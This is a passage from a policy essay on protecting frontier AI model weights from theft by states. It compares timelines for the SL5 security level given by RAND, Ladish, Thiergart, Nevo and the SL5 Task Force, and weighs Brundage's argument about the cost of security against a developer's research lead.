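The proposed standard also works poorly against a patient state, because the state can begin its attack long before the decisive model exists. If the risk is constant, a system with an 80 per cent chance of holding out for two years has a 57 per cent chance of holding out for five, and a 90 per cent chance over two years falls to 77 per cent over five. A developer could restart the two-year period at its original odds by searching its network thoroughly and moving the weights to new systems before a decisive model arrives.

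Standards with different time limits are easy to misjudge. The *AI 2027* security forecast requires a 95 per cent chance of stopping a theft that takes less than two months. If the risk of theft stays constant, that implies only about a 54 per cent chance of holding out for two years, although the requirement sounds stricter than the forum's standard.

### How long SL5 would take

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, that it would probably require help from the national security community, and that some of the work could take years. SecurityWeek reported RAND's estimate as five years. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish gave five years as the upper end of what RAND suggested for research and development. Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team and now runs the non-profit Palisade Research, said he did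 not know enough to judge whether that was right. He guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget.

Later estimates are shorter. In *Security*, a talk given in May 2025, Thiergart wanted American developers to have the option of SL5 within three years. She thought the work needed to happen in one to two years and was already "probably about three years late". In an IFP essay, Nevo calls the United States "years away" from being able to protect AI systems against hostile states. He proposes a national programme lasting two to three years, including secure data centres costing tens of billions of dollars.

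By March 2026 the SL5 Task Force was aiming for 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues list what a developer can't add at short notice, such as buildings, hardware and trained security staff. Chip makers need years to develop new security features, so developers have to ask for them during chip design. Senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic took part in the effort, though they may not endorse everything in the draft.

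These estimates describe when a developer could have SL5 and are not predictions that any developer will. Most come from people who want governments and companies to start immediately, so they have some reason to stress how long the work takes. Still, all the estimates for building SL5 from current practice are longer than a year or two, and Aschenbrenner likewise wrote in *Situational Awareness* that protecting weights takes years of preparation and practice.

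This is too late if the fastest forecasts are right and an intelligence explosion happens in 2027, but there is time if the decisive model arrives in the early 2030s and the work continues.

The Task Force wants developers to be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. In the calculation above, the state has the weights four months after the model exists. The developer would therefore have to start at least two months before the model existed to finish before the theft, or five months before if the state recognised the model at once. Anthropic was still unsure how much Mythos Preview could speed up research weeks after its staff began using the model, so a developer that waited for proof would probably miss either deadline.

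RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argues that developers could take a smaller step today by using proven technology to build SL5 centres for running finished models. The centres would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, which suits a government using a model for national security much better than a company using one for research. Nevo suggests that pilot centres could also serve as emergency shelters for models whose importance became clear only after training.

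A shelter protects a model from the day the model moves in. A state with access to the training systems could have copied the weights before then, but only if it had already decided that the model was worth stealing. If the state needed three months to decide, moving the model within those three months would be in time.

A participant in another online debate described what might happen if strong security came late. A developer with weak security builds a model that speeds up AI research tenfold, and China steals it immediately. The American government then secures the company, so later models are safe, but the United States has to race towards far more capable AI to stay ahead. If extreme security had been ready earlier, the country would have had a larger lead and a stronger position in negotiations. In this scenario the theft still matters after later models are secured, which is a reason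 to protect the first model that can speed up research even if a better one will soon replace it.

### Brundage on cost and proportion

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* in reply to people who think nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth it. He takes their argument seriously. Companies are only months ahead of their closest competitors, so none could accept a measure that halved the speed of its research or drove its researchers to a rival. Requiring security clearances for everyone would not work either, because many essential staff are not American citizens.

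Brundage proposes protecting fewer things well. He expects that guarding a large share of algorithmic secrets would be too costly. It makes more sense to focus on weights, because the file is huge and almost nobody, including researchers, needs direct access to it. He compares them to the private keys that secure internet traffic, which companies routinely protect while billions of people depend on them. He wants the strictest protection only for some models, and he wants companies and governments to share the cost of developing it.

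Brundage wants stealing a model to cost much more than recreating it. He thinks countries have achieved this with nuclear weapons, since building one is easier than stealing one. The comparison works less well for a decisive model, which a rival may be unable to build for a year at any price. That rival would pay far more to steal the model than to train its own later, so the defender would have to make the theft slow as well as expensive.

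Slowing research by 10 per cent for three years sets a developer back about 3.6 months. If the attacking state has one foothold and the rival is 14 months behind, lengthening the theft from one month to seven saves an expected 4.4 months of the developer's lead. If the longer theft required that slowdown, the developer would come out less than a month ahead. If the rival were only seven months behind, the developer would lose more time than it saved. A 50 per cent slowdown would set the developer back 18 months, more than the entire 14-month lead.

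The balance changes if the developer builds the protection early but uses it only when needed. A 10 per cent slowdown over the last six months would delay the developer by about 0.6 months. Brundage imagines a setting that trades convenience for security and can be adjusted for each model, and both Nevo and the Task Force want to make SL5 available without requiring anyone to use it yet. The saving depends on tightening security in time, so the developer has to judge months in advance which model will need the protection. A state that sees the change may then identify the same model.
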